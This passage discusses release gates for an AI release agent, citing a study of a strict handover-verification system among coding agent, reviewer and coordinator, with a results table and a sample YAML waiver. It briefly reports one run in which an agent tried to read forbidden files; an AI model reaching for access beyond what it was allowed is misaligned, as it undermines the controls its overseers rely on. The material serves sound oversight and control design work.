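The simplest rule, blocking a release whenever any binding fact is unknown, would block every release, because the team can never verify which program is running on the remote pull-request server. The release agent has four original bindings with six parts each, which makes 24 facts. Even if the team could verify each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 24 would be verified for only 29 percent of releases.

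In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks a strict gate can have. The LoopSkill system controls handovers between a coding agent, a reviewer and a coordinator. It lets work proceed only if the identifiers and digests of the task, code and report all match. The researchers tested three setups on the same 20 programming tasks, with 30 minutes for each.

| Setup | Correct solutions |
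| --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs completed the procedure, so even the seven correct solutions never received final approval. In eight runs, the agent's report or its reference to the code didn't meet the format's requirements. Six runs failed during setup or because of mismatched identities, and three failed while recovering lost messages. The other two involved a startup error and an attempt to read forbidden files.

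The study is exploratory. Zhao and colleagues had planned 140 runs but cut the number to 60 after seeing interim results. They also didn't measure how often LoopSkill correctly stopped bad evidence, so the results show the gate's drawbacks but not its benefit. Many of the failures came from making a language model copy digests and identifiers into exact formats, a task the researchers recommend giving to ordinary software. The same applies to an inventory of access, because a program that reads a token's scope from the registry will make fewer mistakes than an agent or a maintainer who types it in.

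A more practical rule is to decide which claims a release needs and block the release only when an unknown affects one of them. Levy and Berger suggest stricter contracts for agents in recurring legal, financial or engineering work than for informal helpers. The release team could require the code and policy claims for every version and treat the confidentiality claim as optional as long as the agent can't read anything confidential.

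When required facts are missing, Koch allows exceptions for a release, but the gate must report the result as "waived", not "pass". Each exception needs an authenticated approver, an exact scope and an end date. Deferring the decision doesn't permit the release. Some controls can't be waived, including the one that ties the evidence to the exact artifact, because without it nobody could tell which release the exception was for.

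An exception for the remote server might look like this, with invented field names:

```yaml
exception: version of the pull-request server unknown
claim: process followed policy
release: "2.5"
reason: operator publishes no digest
compensating_check: a person reviews every pull request
approved_by: maintainer-2
expires: 2027-01-31
```

This exception is reasonable once. But if the operator still hasn't published a digest when the team prepares version 2.6, someone may just copy the file and change the number. After a few releases, the maintainers will approve it without reading it, and they may do the same with a new exception beside it. The team should count how often it renews each exception. If this one remains after three or four releases, the team should run its own copy of the server, switch to GitHub's built-in pull-request output, or remove the requirement from its policy and stop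 claiming to meet it.
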